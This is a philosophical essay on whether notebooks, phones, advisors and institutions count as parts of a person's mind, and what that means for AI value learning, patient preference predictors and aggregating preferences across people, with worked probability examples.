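Ludwig suggests that supporters of the extended mind could accept the explosion of beliefs because it covers only simple facts. Laura could know a great deal about Darwin's life without understanding his science. They could also accept the beliefs but deny that they are knowledge. Smart points out that, on one popular theory, people know something only if their own abilities help explain why they are right about it, and Laura's abilities usually had no part in producing what Wikipedia says. Neither response helps a value learner, because its calculations depend on what a person believes, whether or not the belief counts as knowledge. Even one simple fact, wrongly attributed, can mislead it badly.

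Suppose a shopper buys a shirt from a brand that abuses its workers. The shopper doesn't know about the abuses, though a quick phone search would have revealed them. A value learner starts with a probability of 0.8 that the shopper cares about such abuses. It assumes that someone who knows about them buys the shirt with probability 0.05 if they care and 0.5 if they don't. It also assumes that someone who doesn't know buys it with probability 0.5, whether or not they care.

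If the learner assumes the shopper knows everything the phone could find, it multiplies 0.8 by 0.05 to get 0.04 for caring, and 0.2 by 0.5 to get 0.10 for not caring. Dividing 0.04 by the sum of the two gives a probability of about 0.29 that the shopper cares. If the shopper buys another shirt from the same brand, that probability falls to 0.04. A learner that assumes the shopper does not know keeps the probability at 0.8, because the shopper is equally likely to buy the shirt whether or not they care.

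The first learner has mistaken the shopper's ignorance of the abuses for indifference to them. An assistant that relied on its estimate might decide not to mention the abuses, and the shopper would keep buying the brand without knowing about them.

Clark and Chalmers's condition of constant use does not support this mistake, because the shopper bought the shirt without consulting anything. The learner errs if it applies the condition to the phone as a whole, which the shopper may use all day, rather than to the information about working conditions, which the shopper has never looked up.

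A learner can also make the opposite mistake by ignoring something the person does rely on, as it would if it ignored Twin Otto's notebook. Suppose another shopper scans every label with an app that reports labour abuses, reads the warning about this brand and buys the shirt anyway. A learner that ignores the app will stay at 0.8, although the evidence supports 0.29. If the shopper reads the warning and puts the shirt back, the probability should rise to 0.88, and the learner will miss this too.

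### A boundary that varies with use

One way to avoid both mistakes is to let the boundary vary with the task. A phone might count as part of a shopper's mind for finding the shop, but not for judging the brands in it. Clark and Chalmers similarly say that the fewer features a case shares with Otto's, the less clearly the word "belief" applies, and that intermediate cases may have no definite answer, or one that depends on the context.

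This works well for prediction if the degree to which the phone counts is the probability that the shopper checked it before buying. The table shows how the learner's estimate depends on that probability, assuming shoppers who care and those who do not are equally likely to check.

| Probability that the shopper checked the brand | Probability that the shopper cares, after one purchase |
|---|---|
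| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.29 |

A learner could use the phone's records to estimate, for each subject, how often the shopper checks. But this estimate describes what the shopper does, and a learner built on the embedded view could use it too.

People who care are probably more likely to check, so a failure to check is some evidence of not caring. Suppose 30% of the shoppers who care look up a brand, and none of the others do. Learning that this shopper did not look it up lowers the probability that they care from 0.80 to 0.74, and the purchase does not change it further. Inferring this much from the shopper's ignorance is reasonable, and the drop is much smaller than the one to 0.29.

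Chalmers has suggested that the boundary could also depend on what we want to explain. We naturally explain why Otto opened his notebook by saying that he did not know where the museum was, but explain why he walked north by saying that he believed it was on 53rd Street. Wikforss replies that the second explanation works because Otto has read the address by then and has it in his head; otherwise he would still be looking in the notebook. The shopper's case supports this reply. To interpret the purchase, the learner needs to determine whether the shopper had learned of the abuses before buying, but it doesn't need to settle what else was part of the shopper's mind.

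Setting the boundary by use doesn't remove the worry about Laura. She looks up birth dates whenever she needs them, so a boundary drawn by subject would still credit her with knowing the birth date of every Moroccan politician on Wikipedia. Drawing it fact by fact could limit her knowledge to the dates she has already looked up. But that would bring back the problem of Tijuana and Guadalajara, because she may have forgotten those dates and would have to look them up again, just like dates she had never seen.

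For a value learner, this part of the worry is fairly harmless. If Laura always looks up a birth date before acting on it, a learner that assumes she already knows it will usually predict her actions correctly. It would misinterpret the search itself, perhaps as idle curiosity. The serious mistakes come from assuming that people know facts they could look up but wouldn't.

How much a person uses a tool in a given task is a poor guide to whether an assistant may alter it. Twin Otto might open his notebook every hour on a trip to New York and then leave it in a drawer for a month. If an assistant needed his permission only while he was using the notebook heavily, it could rewrite the addresses in it during that month without asking him.

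## Whether preferences, and not only beliefs, can be stored outside the head

Otto wants to go to the museum because he heard about the exhibition, and his notebook gives him the address. Clark and Chalmers explain his walk there by a conscious desire to visit the museum together with a standing belief about where it is. Only the belief is in the notebook, but value learning mainly aims to infer the desire.

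Clark and Chalmers suggest in parentheses that a waiter who remembers a customer's favourite meals might even be "a case of extended desire", but they don't develop the idea.

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by what it means for them not to match the world. If the museum moves, Inga's belief about its address is mistaken, whereas if the museum is closed, her desire to see it is unsatisfied but not mistaken. If the customer has gone off fish and the waiter still remembers it as the favourite, the waiter is mistaken. By this test, the waiter has a belief about the customer's desire, not the desire itself.

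Suppose Otto decides to become a vegetarian, writes "I don't eat meat" in his notebook, checks it before every meal and always follows it. The entry guides his meals much as a remembered resolution would guide Inga's. Anyone who counts the museum's address in Otto's notebook as one of his beliefs will find it hard to deny that this entry is one of his standing preferences. Gertler, who counts only conscious states as parts of the mind, would deny both.

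Gertler also considers what would follow if states outside the head could produce behaviour directly, without a conscious thought in between. In the example, Otto programs a robot based on his beliefs and desires at the time. Long afterwards, the programming makes the robot hit his knee, and his leg kicks out. If the robot's stored information still counts as Otto's beliefs and desires, the kick seems to count as something he did, which is absurd.

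A value learner could make a similar mistake with a standing order. Suppose someone signs up for a monthly box of meat and forgets about it. If the learner treats the order as a desire that produces a new choice each month, it will count 36 choices after three years, even though the customer made only one.

### Four readings of a note about meat

In January, Marta writes "eat less meat" in her notes. In March, an assistant that has read the note sees her order a steak. What the assistant should infer depends on what kind of thing the note is.

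If the note expresses a desire, Marta may have two desires that conflict. She wants to eat less meat and she wants this steak, and tonight she chose the steak. The learner should keep both desires in its model and estimate how strong each one is.

The note could instead be a belief about a desire, meaning that Marta thought she wanted to eat less meat. People can be wrong about what they want, so the steak would be some evidence that she misjudged herself, and the note would deserve about as much trust as anyone's description of their own character.

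People make plans so that they don't have to reopen a question each time it comes up. Marta's plan was to eat less meat, not to give it up, so one steak may be consistent with it. To tell whether she is following it, the learner would have to compare several weeks of meals with what she ate before January.

Finally, Marta may have written the note as a command to her later self because she expected to be tempted. In that case, ordering the steak is weak evidence that she has changed her mind.

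Suppose the learner assigns a probability of 0.7 to Marta still endorsing the note, and assumes that if she doesn't, she orders steak at half her restaurant meals. If she keeps to her plans, she would order steak at only 10% of those meals while she still endorsed the note. If she wrote the note because she often gives in, she might order steak at 40% of them and still endorse it.

| What the learner assumes about the note | Probability that she endorses it after one steak | After three steaks in a row |
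|---|---|---|
| A plan by someone who keeps her plans | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| A command by someone who often gives in | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The words "eat less meat" are the same in both rows, so the learner needs other evidence to choose between them, such as whether Marta avoids steakhouses or asks friends to order for her. It could also ask her, though her answer may depend on whether it asks before or during dinner.

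Marta's note fairly clearly fails Clark and Chalmers's condition of constant use, because she ordered without looking at it. That makes it a poor candidate for a standing desire outside her head, though it could still record a desire that is in her head.

### Preferences that people form while choosing

All four readings assume that Marta has some settled attitude to meat. Psychologists have found that people often form a preference only when asked for one, and that their answer depends on how the question is asked.

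In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students chose one bet from each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students (73%) contradicted that choice by putting a higher price on the riskier one.

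Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation was that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. A learner that saw only the students' choices would infer that they preferred the safer bets, and one that saw only their prices would infer the opposite. More of the same data would make each learner more confident in its conclusion without reducing the disagreement between them.

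Economists who want to give people what they prefer have often treated inconsistencies in people's choices as mistakes and tried to work out what people would choose without them. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this preference purification. They argue that it assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices, and that there is no psychological reason to believe in this agent. One of their examples is a cafeteria where people tend to take whichever food is most prominent. Even a customer with perfect information, reasoning and self-control, who knows exactly how much sugar is in the cake, could want it more when it is at the front. This involves no error of reasoning, so perfect reasoning need not produce one fixed ranking of cake and fruit.

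The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct for people's mistakes without believing in an inner agent. This seems right about Twin Otto, since a learner can allow for the wrong address in his notebook without supposing that he has a perfect reasoner inside him. The reply helps less with the bets, because nothing shows whether the students' choices or their prices were the mistake. The objection he was answering therefore bears on value learning too, since a learner that divides a person into a reward function and an error-prone planner assumes there is a reward function to find.

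Writing can therefore help create a preference, which it does not do in the usual examples. Suppose one of the students notices the inconsistency, writes "take the safer bet" on a card and follows it from then on. The student had no settled preference to record, and writing the card helped create one. If the student relies on the card in every later choice, it is a better candidate for a preference stored outside the head than the waiter's memory. Someone who holds the embedded view can still say that the card reminds the student of a decision made in the head.

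Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems should stop treating preferences as fixed targets. They describe preferences as layered, from immediate wants through practical goals to a person's identity and most general values. Marta's appetite for steak and her resolution belong to different layers, and Kanwal and Tran point out that it is unclear which layer should have authority. They also cite evidence that people plan to wait for a better reward when both rewards are distant, but prefer the sooner one as it gets close. Marta wrote her note when no steak was in front of her, which may explain the conflict but doesn't show which preference is really hers.

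They propose limiting how an AI system may affect the way a person's preferences develop. In their model, the next state of the world and of the person's preferences and beliefs depends on the present states, what the system does and how it presents the options. They rule out some courses of action even if these would satisfy the person. One rule limits how much conflict may build up between the layers. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, would not much prefer that things had gone differently. The others limit how far and how fast the system may shift preferences, forbid it to make factual errors worse, and favour keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

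Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure any of this and how strict the limits should be. Their model also represents the state of the world separately from the state of the person's preferences, so anyone applying it to the student's card would still have to decide which of the two the card belongs to.

### Whether the head contains what the learner needs

The researcher Alex Flint doubts that a learner could find everything it needs by examining a person's body or brain. Flint imagines an AI that will take charge of a rainforest where people live among many other species. Its designer doesn't know what would be good for the whole forest, and hopes the AI can find out by studying part of it. Nobody would trust this plan if the AI studied only a human toe, however clever its method, and a rabbit seems hardly better. Flint asks why a human brain should be different, and how information about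 what is good for the forest would have got into it.

Flint argues partly from introspection. Flint's intentions have changed through encounters with the world. Nobody could have discovered the present ones by examining a younger Flint, because much of what shaped them was still outside Flint. Flint expects future intentions to develop the same way, and so wouldn't trust an AI that looked for them in Flint's present body and brain.

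This argument shows at most that information about a person's values lies outside the person, not that the values themselves do. Suppose Marta has never tasted an olive. Whether she will like olives depends partly on their chemistry, so a learner predicting her tastes should study olives as well as Marta. But if she does come to like them, that preference won't be located in the olives. The vegetarian entry in Otto's notebook supports the stronger claim better, because on the extended view, changing the entry would change what Otto prefers now, whereas changing the olives would change only what Marta comes to like.

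Flint's worry wouldn't go away if the learner counted notebooks as parts of people, either. Otto's notebook contains what he has already written, and neither it nor his brain contains anything about things he has yet to encounter. Flint also wants to know whether satisfying preferences is the right aim, and how to weigh the welfare of other creatures. A complete record of what Marta wants might leave both questions open.

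### A predictor for patients who cannot speak

Doctors often have to act on the preferences of someone who can no longer express them. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state who left no instructions. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her artificially. The usual standard in such cases is substituted judgment, under which relatives try to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that doctors should act on the answer.

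Relatives are not very good at predicting patients' preferences. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and others found that they were right 68% of the time. An earlier proposal was to use population surveys, since treatment preferences correlate with characteristics such as age, gender and religious affiliation, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains. Critics objected that a guess about S based on other young women ignores her own values.

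Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. Developers would further train a large language model on material from one patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and social media activity. They could add the patient's answers to questionnaires, or answers from friends and relatives. The predictor would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how certain the patient was and how much they wanted their family to be involved. Developers could give medical records more weight than shopping history by training the model on the records more times. Patients could exclude material, such as social media posts from more than ten years ago that no longer reflect who they are.

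Earp and colleagues use S's emails as evidence of her preferences, so their proposal doesn't require the emails to be parts of her mind. They expect the predictor to advise relatives and doctors without replacing them.

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox doubted that a language model could apply a patient's own reasoning, but they later helped to build and test a simpler predictor using other machine-learning methods. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models that used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used the kind of data found in health records, and the third used richer personal information. All three did better than the participants' own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%.

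This shows that a computer can match relatives at predicting one common decision. It is weaker evidence for training on a patient's writings, because the researchers used survey answers, and even the demographic model predicted more accurately than the partners.

Evidence about language models is mixed. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether models could predict a person's decisions about who should receive a kidney from 20 examples of that person's other decisions. The examples helped little or not at all. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples predicted about 82% of the decisions, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided. The examples therefore contained enough information to predict most decisions, but the language models failed to use it. However, the study put the examples in the prompt, whereas Earp and colleagues propose training models on such examples.

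*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to critics, cites a more encouraging study of 1,052 people. Each person gave a two-hour interview, and a language model then answered survey questions as that person. Its answers matched theirs about 85% as well as their own answers matched when they retook the survey two weeks later. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that this model had the whole interview in its prompt, which is also a different method from the P4. The researchers also had to adjust the score because people's answers changed within two weeks, and a patient who has lost capacity may have written the relevant email years ago, so their preferences could have changed since.

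### Old statements and recent doubts

Marchegiani's main argument is a dilemma. If a patient's writings contain clear evidence about the decision, relatives and doctors should read that evidence directly. If the writings don't contain such evidence, the P4 will fill the gap with patterns from other people's writing and present the result as the patient's own view.

The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is many small hints. Hundreds of remarks about independence, pain and family might together favour one treatment, even if no single remark would persuade anyone. A model could combine them in a way that relatives reading a few quotations could not. But Marchegiani also points out that nobody can currently tell whether a P4's output came from such hints or from data about the general population, so relatives wouldn't know how far to trust it.

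Marchegiani's example of Alice shows how old records can mislead. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that taught that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, and she often repeated this in messages and online. More recently, she told a close friend that she was having doubts. After a car crash leaves her unconscious, a model trained on all her messages would probably favour life support, because her old view appears in them far more often than her doubts.

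A learner can avoid this if it models how views change. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone in Alice's position switches from one view to the other. The probability that she holds the same view after *n* years is then:

P(same view) = ½ × (1 + 0.9ⁿ)

After ten years, the probability that Alice's view is unchanged is 0.67. Forty messages from ten years ago could make the learner certain of what she thought then, but they could not raise the probability that she still thinks it above 0.67. One recent remark against life support could outweigh all forty. If 80% of the time Alice tells this friend what she really thinks, the remark raises the probability that she now opposes life support from 0.33 to 0.66.

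A learner cannot rely on dates alone. In Marchegiani's example, Alice kept defending her old view to her family because she feared their judgment, so some of her most recent messages support the view she was starting to doubt. A learner would therefore have to consider whom she was writing to. Marchegiani's alternative is a search tool that shows relatives the patient's own words on both sides, with the date, source and context of each. This lets relatives see such differences, but it exposes more of the patient's private life and leaves them to decide what the quotations mean.

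Marta's steak order is also more recent than her note, but it should count in the same way as Alice's remark only if it shows what Marta now wants on reflection. If she wrote the note in January because she knew she would be tempted, it may be a better guide than her present behaviour.

### Predicting a choice and making one

Even a perfectly accurate predictor might lack the authority to speak for a patient. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making*, what makes a decision on someone's behalf legitimate is mainly that it rests on a will the person has reflected on and expressed, and a prediction is not an expression of will. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, similarly argues that other benefits could justify these tools, such as honouring a patient's identity or making the decision less of a burden for relatives. Marchegiani reports Annoni's further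 point that remarks in old messages usually reveal attitudes and inclinations, whereas an advance directive is a decision. (An advance directive is a document in which people state, while they still can, which treatments they would accept.)

Earp and colleagues reply that relatives also rely on remembered remarks, and that nobody thinks this fails to respect the patient. The comparison supports using a P4 as evidence, but relatives usually also have a recognised role in the decision, and a model doesn't gain that role by being accurate. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if the P4 performed as well as its supporters hope, relatives and doctors might feel morally or even legally bound to follow it.

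Several critics would rather spend the money on advance directives. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of effort have persuaded few people to write them, and that directives often fail to cover the situation that arises. They also cite a review that found no evidence that such planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals. These are good reasons to want an alternative for patients without a directive, but they don't justify letting a prediction override a clear and recent directive.

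Another dispute is over what a P4 should predict. Earp and colleagues agree with one of their critics that it should identify the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen something else. In their example, a patient would have refused a drip because of a morbid fear of needles, and they think doctors should not withhold it for that reason. This is preference purification again, and it creates a problem for testing, because researchers check predictors against what people say they would choose. A P4 that correctly predicted the refusal would score well but fail to do what Earp and colleagues want.

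One way round both problems is to use the predictor earlier. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that a P4 could draft an advance directive while the patient can still correct and approve it. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a prototype that does part of this. It takes people through medical scenarios, shows them the values behind each recommendation and points out inconsistencies. In an early version, participants and the system agreed 86.7% of the time.

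A directive that the patient had corrected and approved would have the authority that a prediction lacks, but it would not be a pure record of what the patient already wanted. Students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments gave different answers when they chose between bets than when they priced them. Similarly, a patient might approve a draft that they would never have written.

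## Advisors and institutions as parts of the principal

People rely on others to remember much about their own affairs that they haven't memorized or written down. A man may have no idea when his aunt's birthday is if his wife has always told him a few days before.

On Clark and Chalmers's view, a man's wife could hold some of his beliefs for him, as the notebook does for Otto. This depends on how much he trusts and relies on her, and how easily he can get an answer from her. Most relationships would meet these conditions only on particular subjects. A client might accept whatever an accountant says about tax but ignore the same accountant's views on music, so only the accountant's beliefs about tax could count as the client's.

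The condition that information be endorsed automatically makes such cases harder to include. Clark's later wording, which Gallagher quotes in *The socially extended mind*, gives other people's opinions as an example of something we do scrutinise. A spouse or an accountant would therefore qualify only if someone accepted what they said with unusually little questioning.

### Courts and contracts

Gallagher thinks this condition is a mistake because checking information critically is a kind of thinking, so the need to check something is no reason to exclude it. Without the condition, much larger things can qualify. Gallagher and Crisafi had already compared legal systems and museums with notebooks and calculators in *Mental institutions* (2008). They use the term "mental institutions" for institutions that people use to do a kind of thinking that would not exist without them. A contract, for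 instance, records a decision several people reached together and then guides what each thinks they may do.

Gallagher's main example is Alexis, who has to judge whether a legal claim is legitimate. She could do this in three ways:

1. She weighs the evidence by her own sense of fairness.
2. Experts tell her which questions to consider.
3. Experts also give her the possible answers and the rules for choosing between them.

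Gallagher argues that some of the thinking happens outside Alexis's head in every version. Even in the first, someone else has assembled the evidence and set the question. In the third, the experts may not do much thinking either, because they may be passing on rules that earlier courts worked out.

The difference between the versions matters to a value learner, whoever does the thinking. Suppose Alexis decides that a landlord may evict a tenant. If she used her own sense of fairness, her decision is good evidence of what she considers fair. If the rules allowed only one answer, it shows only that she follows the rules, not whether she wants the tenant to leave. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that people often decide by asking what is appropriate for someone in their role, and that models of individual preference represent this badly. A learner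 that ignored the rules would misjudge Alexis, much as the learner that ignored Twin Otto's notebook misjudged him.

Gallagher hedges on whether the legal system is part of Alexis's mind. Institutions at least make such thinking possible, and on the most liberal reading, they are part of it. Gallagher defends the liberal reading with a study of judges, in which the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero during each session and returned to about 65% after a break for food. Critics have since pointed out that the cases did not come up in random order, but this does not affect Gallagher's point. Gallagher counts hunger as a mere cause, because a judge could reach the same kind of judgment without it. Without the rules of evidence, however, the result would not be a legal judgment at all.

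This difference is real, but it doesn't show that the rules do any thinking. Without the rules of chess, no move could be checkmate, but the player still finds the move. Similarly, the law could make Alexis's conclusion a verdict without being part of the thinking that led her to it.

Gallagher also replies to the worry about cognitive bloat by saying that a court is part of someone's thinking only while that person is working with it in the right way, much as John Locke held that people come to own things by working on them. But the landlord and the tenant are both working with the court, at the same time and against each other. If the court is part of both their minds, then a tenant who loses has in some sense reached the verdict too. The tenant would surely reject this description, and the two went to court because they wanted a decision from someone on neither side.

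*The Devil's in the details*, a reply to Gallagher, argues that whether extending minds in this way is fruitful depends on how the components are connected in particular cases. A diary that a judge checks every morning is much more like Otto's notebook than the whole court is.

### Degrees of support

The philosopher Kim Sterelny describes such cases without having to say where anyone's mind ends. Colombetti and Krueger, in *Scaffoldings of the affective mind*, explain that Sterelny starts from the way animals change their surroundings and then adapt to the result, as beavers do when they build a dam. People make calendars, maps and written languages that help them think, and pass them on to their children. Sterelny compares such scaffolding by how much people trust it, how closely it and its user have adapted to each other, and how many people share it.

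One of Sterelny's examples of shared scaffolding comes from the theatres of Shakespeare's time, where actors had to master many parts with very little rehearsal. None of them had the full text of the play. They worked from their own parts and a chart of the scenes, called a plot, which the company put up for everyone to use. Because of the plot, they did not have to memorise the order of the scenes or everyone's entrances and exits, and could concentrate on their lines. The plot helped all the actors, but it was not adapted to any one of them in the way a cook's knives become adapted to the cook.

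A notebook, an accountant and a court would have very different positions on these scales:

| Support | Trust | Fit with one user | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's notebook | Almost complete | Very close | One |
| An accountant | High on tax, lower elsewhere | Partial | Dozens of clients |
| A court | Often contested by the losing side | Slight | Everyone under its authority |

Sterelny regards cases like Otto's as one extreme of a much larger range and thinks any line between parts of a mind and resources for it is arbitrary, though he doesn't reject the extended mind thesis. Colombetti and Krueger like this approach because people on both sides of the debate can accept it. It also suits a value learner, which could estimate how far a person trusts each source and predict their choices accordingly. It is less useful for deciding when an assistant needs someone's permission,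 because the scales have no natural cut-off.

Greenwood (2015), in *Is mind extended or scaffolded?*, replies to Sterelny that some important scaffolding between people is one-to-one and reciprocal. A couple who have relied on each other's memory for forty years might come close to Otto and his notebook on all three scales, but they would still be two people.

### Advisors with minds of their own

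Otto's notebook can contain errors, but it has no motive to mislead him. Parsell (2006) sets out an argument, based on Sterelny's work, that this difference between notebooks and people matters to the trust-and-glue conditions. People cannot directly see one another's motives, so they watch for signs of cheating. This takes attention, and it means that they do not automatically endorse what others tell them. Other people's advice would then fail Clark and Chalmers's conditions for being part of the recipient's mind. Clark disputes this conclusion. Some people do stop being on their guard with a spouse or an old friend, but the spouse or friend still has separate interests.

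Suppose a value learner assigns a probability of 0.7 to Nora being cautious with money. She then puts her savings into a risky fund on the recommendation of her accountant, whose advice she always follows. If he considers only his clients' attitudes to risk, and recommends this fund to 20% of the cautious ones and 80% of the others, the learner should lower its probability to 0.37. But if the fund pays him a commission and he recommends it equally often to both kinds of client, Nora's purchase is no evidence of whether she is cautious, and the probability should stay at 0.7.

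A supporter of the extended mind could describe the commission as a source of bias in Nora's extended mind, like a mood that colours her memories. The learner would then make the right prediction. But Nora would want to know about the commission, and her accountant would rather she didn't find out. A model of only one person cannot properly represent this conflict.

Advisors can also change their minds, and Clowes and colleagues use this to raise a dilemma. Suppose Sam relies completely on his wife Ruth's opinion of which friends can keep a secret. Ruth stops trusting their friend Leo after hearing that he has been gossiping. If her opinion of Leo was part of Sam's mind, she has altered Sam's mind without his consent. A rule against this would require her to get his permission before changing her own opinion. Clowes and colleagues conclude that a complete ban on altering extended minds without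 consent is inconsistent with everyone's freedom to revise their own beliefs. The ban might still work if it covered notebooks but not people.

Supporters of the extended mind could avoid this problem by denying that people can be parts of one another's minds. They could also accept that it is sometimes permissible to change part of someone's mind without asking. The second reply fits better with what Clark and Chalmers wrote, since they claimed only that interfering with a person's surroundings is in some cases as serious as interfering with the person. Ruth probably ought to tell Sam what she has heard about Leo, but this doesn't give Sam a veto over what she believes. If she still trusted Leo and told Sam otherwise to keep the two men apart, she would wrong Sam by lying to him, whether or not her beliefs are part of his mind.

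Responsibility causes a similar problem. Clowes and colleagues observe that supporters of the extended mind usually hold people at least partly responsible for what their extended minds produce. If Nora's accountant is part of her mind and secretly invents an expense on her tax return, the fraud would seem to be partly hers. She may well have to pay the missing tax, but she can also sue her accountant, whereas she couldn't sue her own memory.

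### Counting an advisor more than once

The most serious mistakes occur when a system serves several people who share an advisor. Suppose it must choose between two options for three clients and their advisor. Option A benefits each client by 1, and option B benefits the advisor by 2. Neither option affects anyone else.

| How the system counts | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four people once | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 |
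| The advisor as part of every client | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |

If the system counts everyone once, A wins by 3 to 2. If it treats the advisor as part of each client, B wins by 6 to 3, although nobody's gains have changed.

Adding clients does not help. With 1,000 clients, A should win by 1,000 to 2, but a system that made this mistake would choose B by 2,000 to 1,000. In such a system, the advisor's gain would outweigh the combined gains of any number of clients as long as it was larger than a single client's gain.

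*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes an argument by the economist John Harsanyi about how a system should serve many people. If the people and the system all meet certain standards of rational choice, and the system prefers whatever everybody prefers, then it must rank each outcome *x* by a weighted sum:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here U₁(x) is how good outcome x is by the first person's preferences, and w₁ is that person's weight. Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal, because someone choosing without knowing which of these people they would be should consider each equally likely. Counting the advisor as part of all three clients gives the advisor a weight of 3 and each client a weight of 1. This would make sense only if the person choosing were three times as likely to be the advisor as any particular client.

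Clark and Chalmers's view does not lead to this mistake by itself, because it concerns the advisor's beliefs, and a belief about tax has no welfare of its own. The mistake also requires assuming that whatever is good for the advisor is good for the client. A designer could easily assume this by accident if they defined each client as a unit that includes the advisor and then measured how well each unit is doing.

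Double counting can happen even if nobody's mind extends beyond their body. Suppose all three clients are fond of their advisor and so say they would prefer option B. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes preferences about one's own welfare from preferences that take everything into account, including other people. Harsanyi's argument applies most naturally to the first kind. If a system adds up the clients' all-things-considered preferences and then adds the advisor's own preference, it could count the advisor's gain four times.

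Treating the advisor as part of the clients' equipment produces the opposite mistake. If option A also made the advisor worse off by 5, the group would lose 2 overall, but a system with no separate entry for the advisor would still record a gain of 3.

A system should treat opinions as carefully as gains. Suppose three clients say an investment is safe, and the system knows that such clients are right about this 80% of the time. If it starts from even odds and treats their opinions as independent, it will put the probability that the investment is safe at 0.98. But if all three are repeating one advisor who is right 80% of the time, the probability should be only 0.80.

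### Support with making decisions

The best case for counting one person's thinking as another's comes from disability rights. Courts have often appointed guardians to decide for people with severe cognitive disabilities. Under supported decision-making, other people help the disabled person decide instead. Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. It requires governments to give them access to the support they may need to exercise that capacity.

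Imagine that Joan, who has an intellectual disability, wants to live near her sister and keep her cat. She cannot follow a tenancy agreement, so a supporter reads two agreements and explains that only one of them allows pets. Joan chooses that flat. She can make this choice with help, but an official who tested her alone might conclude that she couldn't and let someone else choose for her. Otto would face the same danger if an official took away his notebook before testing whether he could manage his own affairs.

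The philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis call this kind of support a mental prosthesis, comparable to an artificial limb. *Supported Decision-Making*, by McCarthy and Howard, explains that on this account the supporter is a mere appendage of the patient's will, and provides the cognitive tools she needs to pursue her own idea of what is good for her. This is close to what Clark and Chalmers say about Otto's notebook. Here the classification has practical consequences, because if the supporter's reading and comparing count as Joan's, the decision is hers and other people have to respect it.

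McCarthy and Howard argue that support is better understood as a collaboration. They emphasise non-domination, which means roughly that nobody should be at the mercy of another person's unchecked power. The two accounts could lead to different behaviour. If Joan wanted to give all her savings to someone she met last week, a mere appendage would help her make the payment. A collaborator could ask why, and she could then explain or think again. But being able to question her plans also lets a collaborator push her towards different ones.

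Article 12 guards against this by requiring that support arrangements respect the person's rights, will and preferences, and be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence. They must also suit the person's circumstances, last for the shortest possible time, and undergo regular review by an independent authority. These rules make sense only if the supporter, unlike Joan's own memory, is separate from her and has interests that could conflict with hers.

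Joan's choice can therefore have her full authority without her supporter being part of her. An AI assistant that helps her move house should act on the choice she made with support, even if she would have chosen differently alone. It should also look out for undue influence. If her choices changed with each new supporter while nothing else in her life changed, they might not really be hers.

### Institutions that stay outside the person

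Some proposals for AI alignment give advisors and institutions an important place without treating them as parts of the person. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For example, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would, which includes admitting uncertainty about what someone wants, helping them make hard choices without pretending to know the best option, and refusing to harm others for them.

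On this approach, Nora's assistant could follow rules about what accountants may do without having to settle whether her accountant is part of her mind. The rules might let the accountant see her receipts and prepare her tax return, but not file it without her approval or hide a commission.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* draws on work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who compare the goal that designers give a robot to an incomplete contract, since nobody can write down a rule for every situation. A contract to carry boxes to a van may not mention a vase in the way, but a human worker knows not to knock it over. Customs, laws and courts supply the terms that the contract leaves out, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that robots will need to use the same sources.

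This gives Gallagher's institutions a large role but leaves them outside the employer's mind. A court might even supply a contract term that the employer dislikes, such as the worker's right to a break. A learner that treated the ruling as part of what the employer wanted would miss that the employer disagreed with it.

Where people have not agreed on a rule, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that systems could follow the one people would agree on if they negotiated. This saves negotiation, but predicting that Nora would agree to a rule does not mean she has agreed to it. Existing norms are not always a safe guide either. The paper acknowledges that many are oppressive and that they can lead people to prefer things that are against their own interests.

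Edelman and colleagues want to align institutions as well as AI systems with what people value. In their example, a social media user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric in the recommendation system, a daily active user count at the company, and quarterly revenue in the market. An AI system could therefore do exactly what the company wants and still serve the user badly.

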